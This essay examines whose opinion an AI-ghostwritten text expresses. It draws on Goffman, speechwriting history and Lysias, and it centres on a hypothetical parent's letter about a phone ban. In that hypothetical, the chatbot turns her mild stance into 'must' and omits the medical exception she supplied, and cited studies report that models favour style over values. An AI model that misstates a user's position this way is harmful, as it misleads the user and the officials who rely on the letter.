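# AI Ghostwriting in a User's Voice and the Authorship of Expressed Opinions

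## What it means for an AI to write in a user's voice

Ghostwriting is writing a text that another person, the named author, presents as their own words. In *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100*, Anderson (2026) traces the English term to a 1908 Nebraska newspaper article. Chatbots have made ghostwriting cheap enough to use for a two-line email.

Anderson, a professor of English, describes ghostwriting as a paid arrangement. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) instead define an AI as a ghostwriter when someone uses its personalized text without acknowledging it. Payment matters little when the writer is a program. Credit is better treated separately from the definition, because a person can sign a letter as her own and still acknowledge the software that helped draft it. An answer that a chatbot gives under its own name is not ghostwriting,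 whatever opinions it contains.

Help with writing made up 21.4% of messages on consumer ChatGPT plans in September 2026, down from 34.1% in July 2024, according to OpenAI data in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). OpenAI samples one million messages from adult account holders each month, and an automated classifier sorts them by subject. The number of writing requests may not have fallen, since adoption has been spreading; OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users. The figure is a rough measure of ghostwriting because the writing category includes translation and comments on text users supplied, and does not separate what people send under their own names from what they keep. The underlying dataset, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), also excludes company accounts, so it probably underrepresents business use.

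### The school board letter

In a hypothetical case, a mother hears that her school district is considering a ban on phones during the school day. She is mildly in favour because her son cannot stop using his, but she wants an exception for children with medical needs, such as a diabetic classmate whose glucose monitor sends readings to a phone. She pastes five of her old emails into a chatbot and adds, in two lines of notes, that she leans towards a ban and that children who need a phone for medical reasons should keep it. She asks for a letter to the school board that sounds like her.

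The draft, which she has not yet sent, sounds like her. It opens with a scene at the breakfast table, as her emails tend to, and it uses short sentences and includes a dry aside about her own screen time. Her sister would think she wrote it. But it also contains the sentence "The board must ban phones from the first bell to the last," and drops the medical exception.

### Voice, stance, values and endorsement

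The mother's sister would recognise her voice, the set of features that mark a text as one person's, such as word choice, rhythm, tone and habits of argument. Some features are easy to count, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of small words like "of" and "but". Habits of argument are harder to measure and to separate from content. If the mother usually writes "I'd lean towards", the phrase is part of how she sounds, but it also expresses how sure she is.

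A stance is a person's position on a stated proposition, including how strongly they hold it. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, use five options, from "Agree strongly" through "Neutral" to "Disagree strongly", and treat an argument as a short passage that gives the reasoning behind the chosen option. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, used a finer scale, on which people rated their agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 for ambivalence. The mother's stance on the proposition "The district should ban phones during the school day" is "Agree", but a reader of the draft would put her at "Agree strongly". Liu and colleagues measured such changes across many propositions and call them stance drift. They call a shift from moderate to extreme on the same side polarization.

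The missing exception is a different sort of error. A scale measures how much someone agrees with a fixed statement, and the mother's statement was "ban phones, except for children with medical needs". A draft could match her mild tone exactly and still misstate her position by applying that tone to a ban without the exception. A test that checks only the strength of agreement could miss this.

Her stances on particular questions come from her values, which are her standing priorities. Here, she might believe that children should be able to concentrate in class and that a rule should have exceptions for children it would harm. Values also apply to cases nobody has raised. A friend who knew her values could guess that she would also want an exception for a pupil who has to be reachable because they look after a sick parent, even though her notes don't mention such a case. Draxler and colleagues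 note that matching generated text to a writer's values or perspective is hard, and that the match influences whether writers accept the text.

Endorsement means reading a text, understanding it and accepting it as a statement of one's own view. Röttger and colleagues required a version of this in their study by asking people to edit an AI-written paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Outside a study, nobody gives that instruction. The mother may skim the draft because the tone is right. She may read every word but take "must" as the usual emphasis in letters to officials, or she may notice the missing exception and send the letter anyway because the deadline is tonight. She hasn't fully endorsed the letter in any of these cases, but the board will receive the same signed text. She might also read "must", think it over and decide that she does want a firm ban. The letter would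 then state her view, even though she didn't hold that view when she asked for the draft.

### Animator, author and principal

The everyday words "speaker" and "writer" can each cover several roles. The sociologist Erving Goffman separated three of them in his essay "Footing", from *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator physically produces the utterance. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say". Goffman called the three together the production format of an utterance.

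People usually assume that one individual fills all three roles, and Goffman thought this so natural that he kept using "speaker" in that sense. But he pointed to well-established exceptions. Someone who reads a deposition aloud animates another person's words and need not believe them. A simultaneous interpreter often voices a speech that the original speaker did not write but is fully committed to. In *Participation*, Goodwin (2004) gives a political example in which a press secretary delivers a statement that a speechwriter composed, and the head of state is the principal, the party socially responsible for it.

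Goffman's principal also acts in some capacity, such as an office holder or a member of a group, and the same person can change capacity in the middle of a meeting. The mother writes to the board as a parent. If she chaired the parents' association and signed with that title, she would also be committing other people to what she wrote.

Goffman was describing talk, so his scheme needs some adapting to fit a letter. The animator only prints the page or presses send, which the mother does herself. Once she signs, she is also the principal, because the board will take the position as hers. The author's role is harder to assign because Goffman gave it two tasks, selecting the sentiments and selecting the words, and a chatbot can take over either in part. The model supplied nearly all the words in the draft, while the mother supplied most of the sentiments, but not the one expressed by "must".

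Goffman's description of the principal also combines two things that can occur separately, having one's beliefs expressed by the words and being committed by them. If the mother signed the draft as it stands, she would commit herself to a position that does not reflect her beliefs. Human speechwriters can produce the same mismatch.

### Four levels of input

How much of the author's role passes to the model depends largely on what the user provides. Four levels are worth keeping apart.

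| What the user gives | In the mother's case | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A bare position | "Write to the school board in favour of a phone ban" | Reasons, strength, any exceptions, all the wording |
| Notes | Her leaning, and the medical exception | Links between the points, emphasis, nearly all the wording |
| A full draft to rewrite | Her own page-long letter, with a request to improve it | New wording, and possibly a new order and emphasis |
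| A finished text to correct | The same letter, with a request to fix spelling and grammar | Corrections only |

Röttger and colleagues covered the upper three rows. Their participants rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed at least two reasons as bullet points and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model produced a paragraph from just one of these. When it received the participant's full paragraph, it was told to "rewrite" or "improve" it. Readers' impressions of the writer shifted most when the model started from the rating or the bullet points, and less, though still clearly, when it started from the person's own paragraph. The study had no correction-only condition, but Röttger and colleagues cite other work in which models altered the meaning of texts after being told to make only grammatical corrections.

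The level also affects what counts as a mistake. If the mother had asked only for a letter in favour of a ban, the model would not have had the medical exception to include, and the omission would have come from a gap in her request. But she put the exception in her notes, so the model left out something it had been given. Using "must" is an error at either level if she said her view was mild, and closer to a guess if she did not.

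Many requests start from existing text. The newsletter forklightning, discussing ChatGPT usage data, reports that editing or critiquing supplied text accounts for 10.6% of all messages and translation for 4.5%. Together they make up more than half of the writing category. Only a minority of writing use therefore involves a chatbot composing opinions from a one-line request, though such requests may still make up a large share of the cases where the model has the most room to fill in a position.

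### How a model acquires a voice

The simplest method is for the user to describe the voice in an instruction, such as "write plainly, keep it short, and sound like a tired but friendly parent." Most people cannot describe their own style very exactly, which is a reason to show the model examples instead.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) compared several ways of doing this, using posts by 50 bloggers. In one, the model received five of a blogger's posts and an instruction to match their style, sentence structure, tone, vocabulary and rhetorical patterns, as the mother did with her emails. In another, a model first read up to ten posts and wrote a profile of the blogger's style, covering features such as formality and rhetorical devices. The text was then generated from that profile, without the original posts. A more elaborate version added posts by three other people, labelled as styles to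 avoid, and measurements such as average sentence length and the most common function words.

All of these work through the prompt, the text a model receives with a request, and leave the model itself unchanged. Further training on a person's writing changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. Draxler and colleagues cite Gmail's Smart Compose as an early everyday example, which combines a general model with a personal one trained on the user's sent messages.

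A user's wording conveys their voice too, even when nobody intends it as a sample. While designing the test, Sawant found that when the request contained the first sentence of a blogger's post, a second model judged that half of the resulting texts could be by that blogger, although the generating model had no other information about the person. When the request contained a neutral summary of the post instead, the figure fell to 22%. Someone who submits a full draft for rewriting therefore supplies a style sample along with the content.

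Draxler and colleagues distinguish personalization by facts, such as a user's attributes and preferences, from personalization by style. The mother's five emails contain some of both, since they show how she builds a sentence and may also mention her son, the school and her past objections. But she asked for a letter that sounds like her, and the methods Sawant compared also target style. None of those methods includes a step for checking the result against what the person thinks.

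### Three questions about one letter

The mother asked for the letter and will sign it, which makes her the principal, and most of its content came from her notes, but the firmness of "must" did not. She did not hold that view when she made the request, and it is unclear whether the model holds views at all. On one view, her signature makes the whole letter an expression of her opinion. On another, the letter expresses her opinion only where she believes what it says, or has at least read and accepted it.

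One letter cannot show whether the model picked up her voice from her writing but not her values. It may have left out the exception because it poorly understood what she cares about, or merely because it tends to make letters to officials forceful. Keeping the exception would not have shown much either, since she had spelled it out. It would be better evidence if the model raised the case of the pupil with the sick parent in its draft, or asked her about it. A model could also capture her values but not her voice, and write a stiff, anonymous letter with every exception she would have wanted.

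What to tell the board is another separate question, because its members read such letters partly as evidence of what parents want and how strongly they want it. From a disclosure at the bottom of the letter, they would learn that AI helped write it, but not that this parent wants a medical exception. If she restored the exception, softened "must" and left out the disclosure, they would understand her position correctly without knowing she had used a chatbot.

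## Whose opinion a ghostwritten text expresses

People argued about whose opinions a ghostwritten text expresses long before chatbots could write one. Dennis Kucinich, a US presidential candidate whose rivals had used ghostwriters for their campaign books, asked, "If a president has a ghostwriter, who's the president?" The literacy scholar Deborah Brandt took the title of her 2007 article on ghostwriting from his question. *Bradnt's "Who's the President?"* (2012), a blog post about the article, recounts the question.

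There are at least four accounts of whose opinion a ghostwritten text expresses. On the endorsement account, an opinion in the text belongs to the named author if she has read the text and endorses it. On the origin account, it is hers only if she formed the opinion and the reasons for it. On the answerability account, it is hers if she can explain, defend and revise it. On the graded account, it can be hers to a greater or lesser degree.

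### Four hard cases

Under all four accounts, a text expresses a person's own opinion if she thinks the matter through, dictates her view and checks the result. The accounts differ when one of those steps is missing.

A speaker may deliver a text she has never seen. Knapp and Hulbert (2017), in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity*, describe the chief executive of a $50 billion company who read out a speech on ethical issues in her industry. Her speechwriter then apologised to the host for her delivery, explaining that he had finished late and she had not seen the text in advance. During the 1920 presidential campaign, Warren Harding found partway through a speech that he disagreed with it, and told the crowd that he hadn't written it and didn't believe what he had just said.

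Two more cases involve the mother's letter to the school board. In the first, she skims the draft and signs it without noticing that the medical exception is missing. In the second, the exception is there, but she notices that "must" is stronger than her actual opinion and signs anyway.

In the last case, the named author adopts the view only on reading the draft. A few weeks into his job as a speechwriter at General Motors, Alan Perlman asked the head of public relations what the chairman should say in a coming speech, and was told to give the chairman a first draft. Perlman told Bruss (2011), in *Ghosting Authenticity*, that he knew then he would have to be the chairman's "alter-intellect". Any view the chairman adopted from reading that draft began with Perlman.

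### The dispute over human ghostwriters

Ernest Bormann, an American communication scholar, criticised ghostwriting in a series of articles beginning in 1956, including "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches" (1961). Knapp and Hulbert quote his argument that an audience comes to know a candidate through what he says, so the candidate has to present himself as he is. Bormann imagined a speech that showed quiet humour, worldliness and a sharp intellect, each supplied by a different collaborator. He concluded that such a speech is a deceit if the speaker is a different sort of man. He also rejected the excuse that busy people should leave writing to specialists. Grimm reports in *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens* (2022) that Bormann thought anyone who accepts this excuse must also give up the premise of most speech courses.

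Bormann's complaint is mainly about character and ability. A witty ghostwritten speech could mislead an audience about a dull candidate's wit and still accurately present policies he sincerely supports.

Defenders of ghostwriting argue that it doesn't deceive audiences, because they know that a speaker may not have written the speech. Critics reply that audiences don't know this. Riley and Brown (1996) tested both claims in *Crafting a Public Image* by surveying university business students. According to Knapp and Hulbert, the students' average guess was that 84% of people in prominent positions use speechwriters. Most of the students also assumed that the speaker takes an active part in developing the material, and most held the speaker responsible for the commitments in a speech, whoever wrote it.

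These answers weaken the charge of deception against executives and politicians, but they are a poor guide to how a school board reads a parent's letter. They also don't settle whose opinion the text expresses, because an audience can know that speechwriters exist without knowing whether a speaker believes a given speech. The students assumed that the speaker had taken part, which would have been wrong in the case of the chief executive with the unread text.

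*Is Ghost Blogging Like Speechwriting?* (Gallicano, Brett and Hopp, 2013) surveyed 291 public relations practitioners about company blogs that appear under an executive's name. Of these, 71.1% accepted undisclosed ghostwriting, provided that the ideas came from the executive and the executive approved the content. The paper cites several writers for the same two conditions, including J. Jeffery Auer, who took part in a 1984 exchange with Bormann on ghostwriting. The result shows what the profession accepts, and many of its members have a stake in the answer, since 53.7% of those whose organisations had blogs said that the stated authors did not write them. The position combines the origin account, which supplies the first condition, with the endorsement account, which supplies the second.

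### Reading the text and standing behind it

Courts routinely accept a version of the endorsement account when a witness swears to an affidavit as her own testimony, even though a lawyer usually wrote it. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson cited this practice in his dissent in *Kingsland v. Dorsey*, a mid-century case about a patent lawyer who had relied on a ghostwritten trade article. Jackson despised ghostwriting and called it "a type of counterfeiting". But as Grimm recounts, he asked why a trade article should have to meet a different standard from an affidavit, which doesn't disclose that a lawyer wrote it.

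People often express their views in words they did not choose, as when they sign petitions, recite creeds or say that a newspaper column is exactly what they think. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) give a philosophical version of this point in *Authorship Without Writing*. They start from Paul Grice's theory that communication requires an intention to make one's meaning understood, which a language model may lack. They argue that the user can supply this intention. If she prompts the model, reviews the output and assents to it as an expression of what she wants to say, she uses the text to communicate her own meaning.

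But people can give this assent with little effort, and nobody else can inspect it. The phrase "stand behind" is also ambiguous. Gallicano and colleagues quote a sample disclosure for an executive's blog in which the executive admits to not writing the posts but adds, "I do read them and I stand behind them." The executive might mean that the posts say what she thinks, or only that she will accept the consequences of publishing them. The mother who signs the overstated letter stands behind it only in the second sense, because she doesn't believe that the board must ban phones.

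*AI commentaries are an abomination*, by Dan Kennedy, quotes the newsletter writer Richard Tofel, who thinks editors should make sure that the person who signs an opinion piece stands behind every word. Paul Gigot, the opinion editor of *The Wall Street Journal*, relied on a looser standard when he defended an article that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying nobody could doubt that it was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". A person could meet Gigot's standard with a letter that gets her general position right and its details wrong, but to meet Tofel's she would have to catch every word she doesn't stand behind, even a single "must".

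A deeper objection to the endorsement account concerns when the opinion was formed. Suppose the mother had never considered how strict a ban should be. When she reads the draft and thinks "yes, that's right", she may be recognising an opinion she already held or forming one because the draft is persuasive. On the endorsement account, the opinion is hers either way, because she holds it by the time she signs. Anyone who finds that unsatisfying is drawn to the origin account.

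### Having formed the thought

Anderson concludes from a century of quarrels over ghostwriting that readers still seem to want the words to come from the mind of the person named. *Brandt and Ghostwriting* (2012) summarizes Brandt's observation of one reason, which is that readers see attentiveness and care when someone takes the time to write. In a later book, which Grimm quotes, Brandt added that a client who hires a ghostwriter saves the time and often still gets the credit for having spent it. Brandt also noted that ghostwriters may do the research, in which case the knowledge in the text comes from them.

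A stronger argument for the origin account concerns how many people contributed reasons. Suppose 200 parents write to the board to say that phones ruin concentration in class. If each parent reached that conclusion from what she had seen at home, the board has 200 separate observations. If one campaigner wrote the argument and 200 parents signed it, the board knows how many parents agree but has only one person's reasoning. The origin of the reasons therefore matters to the board even if every signature is sincere.

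Applied strictly, though, the origin account leaves people with very few opinions of their own, because they take most of their views, and the reasons for them, from parents, friends, teachers and newspapers. For example, Theodore Sorensen, John F. Kennedy's speechwriter, said that Kennedy dictated parts of his inaugural address from Sorensen's early draft. That draft drew on campaign speeches the two men had written together, which borrowed from earlier statesmen and writers. Knapp and Hulbert quote Sorensen's view that the question of ultimate credit was obscure, and "as it should be". On the origin account, the address would express hardly any of Kennedy's own opinions.

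A milder origin account would require only that the named author now has her own reasons for the opinion, wherever she first met them. The mother could read an argument in the draft, test it against what she knows about her son's school, and accept it on that basis. This version avoids the problem with newspapers and teachers, but it is close to the answerability account because it depends on what she can do with the thought now rather than on where the thought started.

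On the origin account, a text can express a person's opinions even if she never reads it, which the account's supporters may not expect. If the chief executive had spent an afternoon explaining her views to her speechwriter, and he had written them down accurately, the speech would express her opinions even though she had never seen it.

### Being able to answer for it

When readers find mistakes in a ghostwritten book, the named author sometimes blames the ghostwriter. Anderson reports that Kristi Noem, the former US secretary of homeland security, did this over a memoir passage about meeting Kim Jong Un, and that the physician David Agus did it over plagiarism in his popular science books. Neither dispute was about an opinion, but a person who gives the same excuse for an opinion disowns it, because she is saying that someone else would have to explain it.

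Other people can test answerability, unlike private assent. A member of the school board can call the mother and ask what should happen to a pupil whose glucose monitor needs a phone. Anderson describes a nineteenth-century court case that depended on a similar test of skill. A sculptor denied that his assistant had made the works he took credit for, and the judge had the sculptor make a bust on the spot.

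According to Knapp and Hulbert, the chief executive took part in a lively discussion with the audience after reading a speech she had never seen. If she could explain and defend what she had just said, she had a better claim to those opinions than an official who rehearses a speech twice but can't answer questions about it. Harding failed this test immediately because he couldn't defend opinions he didn't hold.

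However, being able to defend a position doesn't show that someone holds it. Knapp and Hulbert quote Robert T. Oliver, who wrote speeches for South Korean officials for 14 years, and Craig R. Smith, who wrote for President Gerald Ford. Both compared ghostwriters to lawyers who defend clients they think guilty. A good lawyer can explain a case, answer objections and revise the argument when new evidence comes in, without believing it. The mother could do the same for a strict ban if the board pressed her.

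The account also wrongly excludes some people. A shy parent, or one who speaks little English, may have a firm and considered view but be unable to explain it when an official questions her. Such people have the most to gain from help with writing. It therefore seems better to treat answerability as evidence that an opinion is someone's own than as the definition of owning it. If the mother could not explain "must", that would be an inconclusive reason to suspect that she never accepted it.

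### Speaking through a proxy

The unread speech resembles a more familiar practice that philosophers call proxy assertion, in which one person makes a statement that counts as another's. A press secretary's statement commits a government because she has the authority to speak for it on certain subjects. Thomas Hobbes set out the basic idea in *Leviathan* (1651), where he called the representative an "artificial" person and held that the person represented owns the representative's words only as far as he has authorised them. Knapp and Hulbert use Hobbes's term when discussing spokespeople, lawyers in court and chief executives who sign letters to shareholders, all of whom communicate on behalf of someone else.

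A ghostwriter supplies words that the client delivers as her own, whereas a spokesperson visibly speaks on the client's behalf. If a chief executive had authorised her speechwriter to write whatever suited the company, that would explain why shareholders may hold her to a speech she hadn't read. It would not make the contents her opinion, since she can be committed to a position she doesn't believe.

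A speech or post may also express an organisation's position rather than anyone's personal opinion. Gallicano and colleagues distinguish a company's official blog from an employee's personal blog, whose views need not be the employer's. An executive's ghostwritten post on an official blog can state the company's policy accurately even if she has never thought about it. The mother writes as one parent and not for an institution, so if the letter misstates her view, there is no other position for it to express.

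Her notes, though, asked for an argument in favour of a ban with a medical exception, and a human spokesperson who dropped the exception would have exceeded the authority the mother gave. On Hobbes's view, she would not own that statement. Although a spokesperson's client can correct a statement after it is made, the mother has to catch the model's error before she signs, because signing makes it her own statement.

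### Authorship in degrees

Many research papers have authors who wrote none of the text. Hurshman and colleagues build their argument on this practice, using two imaginary professors. Professor Smith gives a junior researcher, Charlie, the thesis of a paper, a rough structure and some citations. Charlie writes a draft and revises it in response to Smith's criticism. Smith then checks the argument and the references and adds her name as senior author. Professor Jones follows the same steps with a language model also named Charlie.

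Smith meets the four criteria that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets for authors:

- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to its data
- drafting the work or revising it critically
- final approval of the published version
- accountability for the whole

Jones contributes the same things, so Hurshman and colleagues argue that if Smith is an author, Jones is one too. They call this "minimal senior authorship" and conclude that journals should either recognise it or revise their criteria, which would probably disqualify many human researchers from authorship as well. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

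A contributor who meets only three of the editors' criteria does not count as an author. Hurshman and colleagues compare degrees of authorship among people who meet them all. They think Jones is probably less of an author than someone who conceives and writes a paper alone. But a model cannot answer for its share of the work, so Jones may have to vouch for every part of the paper, while Smith can rely on Charlie for some of it. They suggest that Jones may be more of an author than Smith in that respect.

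The mother could meet comparable criteria without writing a sentence. She supplied the position and the exception. If she also read the draft critically, had the model change "must", approved the result and agreed to answer for it, she would have done for her letter what Smith did for the paper. If she only skimmed the draft, she would not meet the requirement to revise it critically.

But the analogy has limits, some of which Hurshman and colleagues point out. They treat authorship in research as a technical notion for recognising many kinds of contribution; one 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccines had more than 15,000 coauthors. They accept that in poetry and literary prose, finding the words is central to the author's work, and that using a model may conflict with authorship in a more basic way. A letter of opinion differs from both because the board needs to know what this parent thinks, not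 how to divide the credit.

For that purpose, a single overall degree can mislead. The letter might be nine-tenths the mother's, but the other tenth might be the word "must", which changes how strongly the position is stated. The graded account is more useful when applied separately to the position, its strength, the reasons and the wording. The table applies all four accounts to the hard cases, with the graded account divided this way.

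| Case | Endorsement | Origin | Answerability | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech delivered unread | Not hers | Hers if she had supplied the ideas | Hers if she can explain and defend it afterwards | From almost nothing to most of the content, depending on her briefing |
| Letter skimmed, exception missing | Hers only in the parts she took in | The leaning is hers, the unqualified ban is not | Not hers as written, since she would restore the exception if asked | Part of the position, little of the wording |
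| Letter knowingly too strong | The firmness is not hers | The firmness is not hers | She could argue for it without believing it | The position, but not its strength |
| View adopted on reading | Hers | Not hers | Hers once she can give reasons for it | The final decision, but not the reasons or the wording |

The letter that the mother knows to be too strong is the easiest case to judge, despite the gap in the answerability account. She doesn't believe the firm version, so it isn't her opinion, although her signature commits her to it. The accounts differ most over the view she adopts on reading the letter. The endorsement account seems right that the view is hers, because people who change their minds after reading an article do hold their new views. The origin account is right about how much independent thinking a reader can infer from the letter. The unread speech is the hardest case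 to settle from outside, because the answer depends on what the speaker already believed and what she had told the writer.

### Opinion and copyright

Owning an opinion is different from owning the copyright in its wording. Grimm explains that under US law, the creator of a work is normally its author, but when the work is "made for hire", the party that hired the writer counts as both author and copyright owner. A company can therefore be the legal author of an essay that none of its executives has read. Without such an arrangement, a ghostwriter might own the copyright in a speech that expresses only the client's opinions. Selling or licensing the wording does not transfer the belief. Permission to use someone's words is another separate matter. When Joe Biden sought the 1988 presidential nomination, he could use his speechwriters' words without complaint. As Dan Kennedy recalls, using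 lines from the British politician Neil Kinnock drove him out of the race, even though he may have believed them just as much.

### When the ghost is a model

Until recently, most people could not afford a ghostwriter. High-end ghostwriters charge sums in the mid-six figures, and Prince Harry's reportedly received $1 million, according to Anderson. A chatbot brings the price of a draft close to zero. Grimm describes three overworked people: a finance executive who hires a ghostwriter for a blog post so that he can attend his children's school performance, a doctoral candidate with a full teaching load, and a student with a full-time job. Grimm finds that the literature on ghostwriting treats only the executive's excuse as reasonable. This double standard is harder to defend now that almost anyone can afford a ghostwritten draft. If reading and approving a text is enough to make its opinions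 the executive's, it is enough for the other two as well.

AI ghostwriting also makes a letter weaker evidence of how much its sender cares. A board member could once infer that a parent who sent a page of careful argument cared enough to spend an evening on it. Now the same page may have taken her two minutes, even if she cares just as much.

Human ghostwriters often learn a good deal about their clients. According to *Brandt and Ghostwriting*, the ghostwriters Brandt interviewed regarded their employers as "controlling agents" of the work and often talked with them to find out what the employers would say and how. Perlman's experience shows that a human ghostwriter may get no briefing. But he worked in the same company as his speakers, and when he wrote for the chief economist, he could ask friends on the economics staff to explain the subject. The mother's chatbot had five emails and two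 lines of notes. It could have asked her a question, but it had never met her and could not have noticed, as her sister would, that a flat demand was out of character.

A human ghostwriter can also act as a check on the client. Oliver told an interviewer that he often wrote against his convictions in minor ways but would resign before writing against his basic ones. The chief executive's speechwriter told both the host and a reporter that she had not seen her text. A model may decline some requests, but it has no career to risk and will not speak privately to the board's chairman after the meeting. More of the checking therefore falls to the named author, as Hurshman and colleagues also conclude about Jones.

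Scale matters most when many people use the same model. A human ghostwriter with a taste for forceful language affects at most a few dozen clients, and another ghostwriter may lean the other way. If a widely used model tends to change "I'd lean towards" to "must", it could do so in thousands of letters, and the errors would add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose that 200 parents each ask it for a letter about the phone ban. They all read their drafts carefully, come to agree with them and could defend them if questioned. On the endorsement and answerability accounts, every letter expresses its sender's own opinion. But the board would be wrong to conclude that 200 parents had independently arrived at a firm demand. The origin account comes closest to identifying this problem because it considers where each parent's view came from, but it is still applied to each parent separately.

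## Whether writing in someone's voice requires sharing their values

Writing for many clients was a profession in ancient Athens. Athenian law required the parties in a lawsuit to address the court themselves, so a litigant who doubted his ability could describe his case to a speechwriter, memorize the speech and deliver it as his own. Lysias, who died around 380 BC, was one of the most admired speechwriters. More than three centuries later, the Greek critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus praised him for *ethopoeia* ("character making") and wrote that he could not find one person in Lysias's speeches who lacked character or vitality.

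A ghostwriter might make a text sound like the client, make it reflect the client's values and priorities accurately, or hold those values himself. The text may not show whether he holds them, since that depends on what he believes.

### Ethopoeia in the Athenian courts

Bruss (2013) argues in *Persuasive Ethopoeia in Dionysius's Lysias* that Dionysius used "ethopoeia" to mean making a client seem trustworthy, whereas scholars commonly describe it as lifelike imitation of a speaker. Dionysius also praised Lysias for giving speakers words that suited their age, family background, education, occupation and way of life, but he treated that as a separate skill, which he called propriety. To make his clients seem trustworthy, Lysias gave them "worthy, reasonable, and fair" thoughts and plain, everyday words. Contrived language would have hurt them, because Athenians distrusted professional speakers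 and a litigant did best if he seemed new to the courts.

In "Against Simon", for example, a man accused of assault tells the court that he had never ventured to sue Simon, though Simon had often abused him and he had even had his head broken. He adds that it would be terrible to exile citizens for wounds from drunken quarrels, games or fights over a courtesan, since everyone regrets these once they come to their senses. These remarks make him sound patient and merciful, whether or not he was.

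Dionysius wrote that Lysias often argued for a client's good character from his parentage, his past actions and the principles behind them. When the facts gave him no such evidence, Lysias "creates his own moral tone" and made the client seem honest through the speech alone. A speech could be excellent ethopoeia, or portrayal of character, and still misrepresent the client's values. It's hard to know whether Lysias shared any of his clients' values. According to *Dionysius of Halicarnassus on Lysias, Rhetoric and Style*, he was a rather hidden figure even to ancient authors, partly because he wrote for other people.

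A litigant facing exile mainly wants to win, whereas the mother writing to her school board also wants its members to know what she thinks. If a chatbot gave her moderate, fair-minded reasons because those persuade school boards, it would be doing what Lysias did. The board might think better of her but misunderstand her position.

### How a voice carries values

Aristotle wrote in his *Rhetoric* that a rustic and an educated person would not say the same things or speak in the same way. He also thought people reveal their character through what they choose and reject. If he was right, a ghostwriter can't copy someone's way of talking for long without also copying some of what they care about.

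Loaded words are the most obvious example. The mother could write that teachers should "confiscate" phones or that they should "look after" them until the last bell, and either verb conveys a judgment of the policy before she has given a reason. The order of her reasons matters too. A letter that opens with the classmate's glucose monitor and comes to concentration later suggests different priorities from one that does the reverse, even if both make the same points.

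A voice also includes things a person won't say. If the mother has never blamed a teacher in an email, even when angry, a sentence that blames the teachers would sound wrong to her sister, even though the mother might use every word in it. Her mild "I'd lean towards" is a similar habit.

But these habits are only partial evidence of values. People pick up blunt words from their families, or put first the reason they expect to persuade instead of the one that matters most to them. A model that learned "I'd lean towards" as a verbal tic could sound like the mother but misstate her view by attaching the phrase to something she has no doubt about, such as whether a diabetic child should be able to check her blood sugar.

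### One voice, two sets of values

There is also a good case that voice can be separated from values. Speechwriters such as Robert T. Oliver sometimes write against their own convictions. In school debates, students argue whichever side they are given, and a sarcastic debater is usually sarcastic on either side.

The mother's letter could go the same way. One version might read:

> My son ate his toast with one hand yesterday because he was holding his phone in the other. I lean towards a ban. He can't stop on his own and, judging by my evenings, neither can I. But a girl in his class needs her phone to read her glucose monitor, and I don't want a rule that makes her ask permission. I'd like the exceptions written first.

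Another might read:

> My son ate his toast with one hand yesterday because the other was busy. I lean towards a ban. He can't stop on his own and, judging by my evenings, neither can I. But I'm wary of exceptions, because every family, mine included, will have a reason to want one, and the parents who argue best will get them. Please write one rule for everybody.

The letters share an opening scene, a dry aside, short sentences and a mild tone. Both writers would agree that the district should ban phones during the school day. But only the first letter expresses the mother's values, because it treats fairness as making room for children whom the rule would harm, while the second treats it as applying the same rule to every family.

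Someone who thinks voice carries values could reply that the second letter isn't in her voice, because she would never ask the board to refuse exceptions. That reply has some merit, since her usual reasons are part of what makes her recognisable. But a ghostwriter who copies only her sentence length and humour can write the second letter without noticing anything wrong.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, separated values from style on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o write pairs of replies to questions people had asked chatbots, with the replies in each pair leaning towards opposite sides of a statement from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They then had each reply rewritten in 16 styles, one for each combination of long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or unconfident, and warm or cold. Human checkers judged 98.6% of the samples they examined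 to be valid. At this coarse level, either view could be expressed in any of the styles.

For opinion writing, though, confidence doesn't belong in a list of styles, because a more confident letter states a stronger stance.

Ghate and colleagues gave six models a description of a user's values and preferred style, then asked them to pick the reply the user would prefer. In some pairs, one reply matched only the user's values and the other matched only the preferred style. When the models weren't told which mattered more, they favoured the style match by about 33 percentage points on average. The preference persisted when the description contained four statements about values and four about style, so the amount of text about values did not cause it.

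The six models date from 2025 or earlier, and some were small. They all chose between finished replies, which is easier than writing one. But developers use models like these to score text during training, and a scorer with this preference might rate a letter that sounds like the mother but expresses someone else's values above a stiff letter that expresses her own.

### What good ghostwriting requires

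The stiff letter would tell the board what the mother wants, so the board could act on it, even though she might dislike it and her sister wouldn't recognise it as hers. A letter asking for no exceptions would mislead the board, however closely it matched the style of her emails. So of the three things a ghostwriter might do, only accurate representation is always necessary in a ghostwritten opinion.

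A ghostwriter can be tactful and still accurate. The mother may be annoyed with the head teacher and prefer not to mention it, and leaving this out doesn't misrepresent her view of phones. Inventing a concern for diabetic children would misrepresent her, because the board would take it as one of her reasons. Lysias's clients could reasonably ask him to show them in their best light, but where he made up their principles, he went further than the writer of an opinion letter should.

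How closely a ghostwriter needs to imitate a client depends on the client. Some people hire ghostwriters to sound better than they do on their own. Dionysius cited a grammarian who compared the orator Isocrates to a painter who gives all his subjects the same clothes and pose. A chatbot that wrote to every school board in one style would deserve the same complaint, but its letters could still be accurate. Imitation becomes essential when the style conveys part of the stance, as "I'd lean towards" conveys tentativeness.

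A ghostwriter doesn't need to share the client's values, because a writer can state a position accurately without agreeing with it. A ghostwriter who disagrees might put less effort into the arguments or choose weak ones. But agreement can also distort a text. A campaigner for phone bans who wrote the mother's letter could easily turn her "I'd lean towards" into "must", because the campaigner feels that strongly.

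A ghostwriter isn't lying when he writes what he doesn't believe. In Goffman's terms, the client is the principal, meaning the person committed to what the words say.

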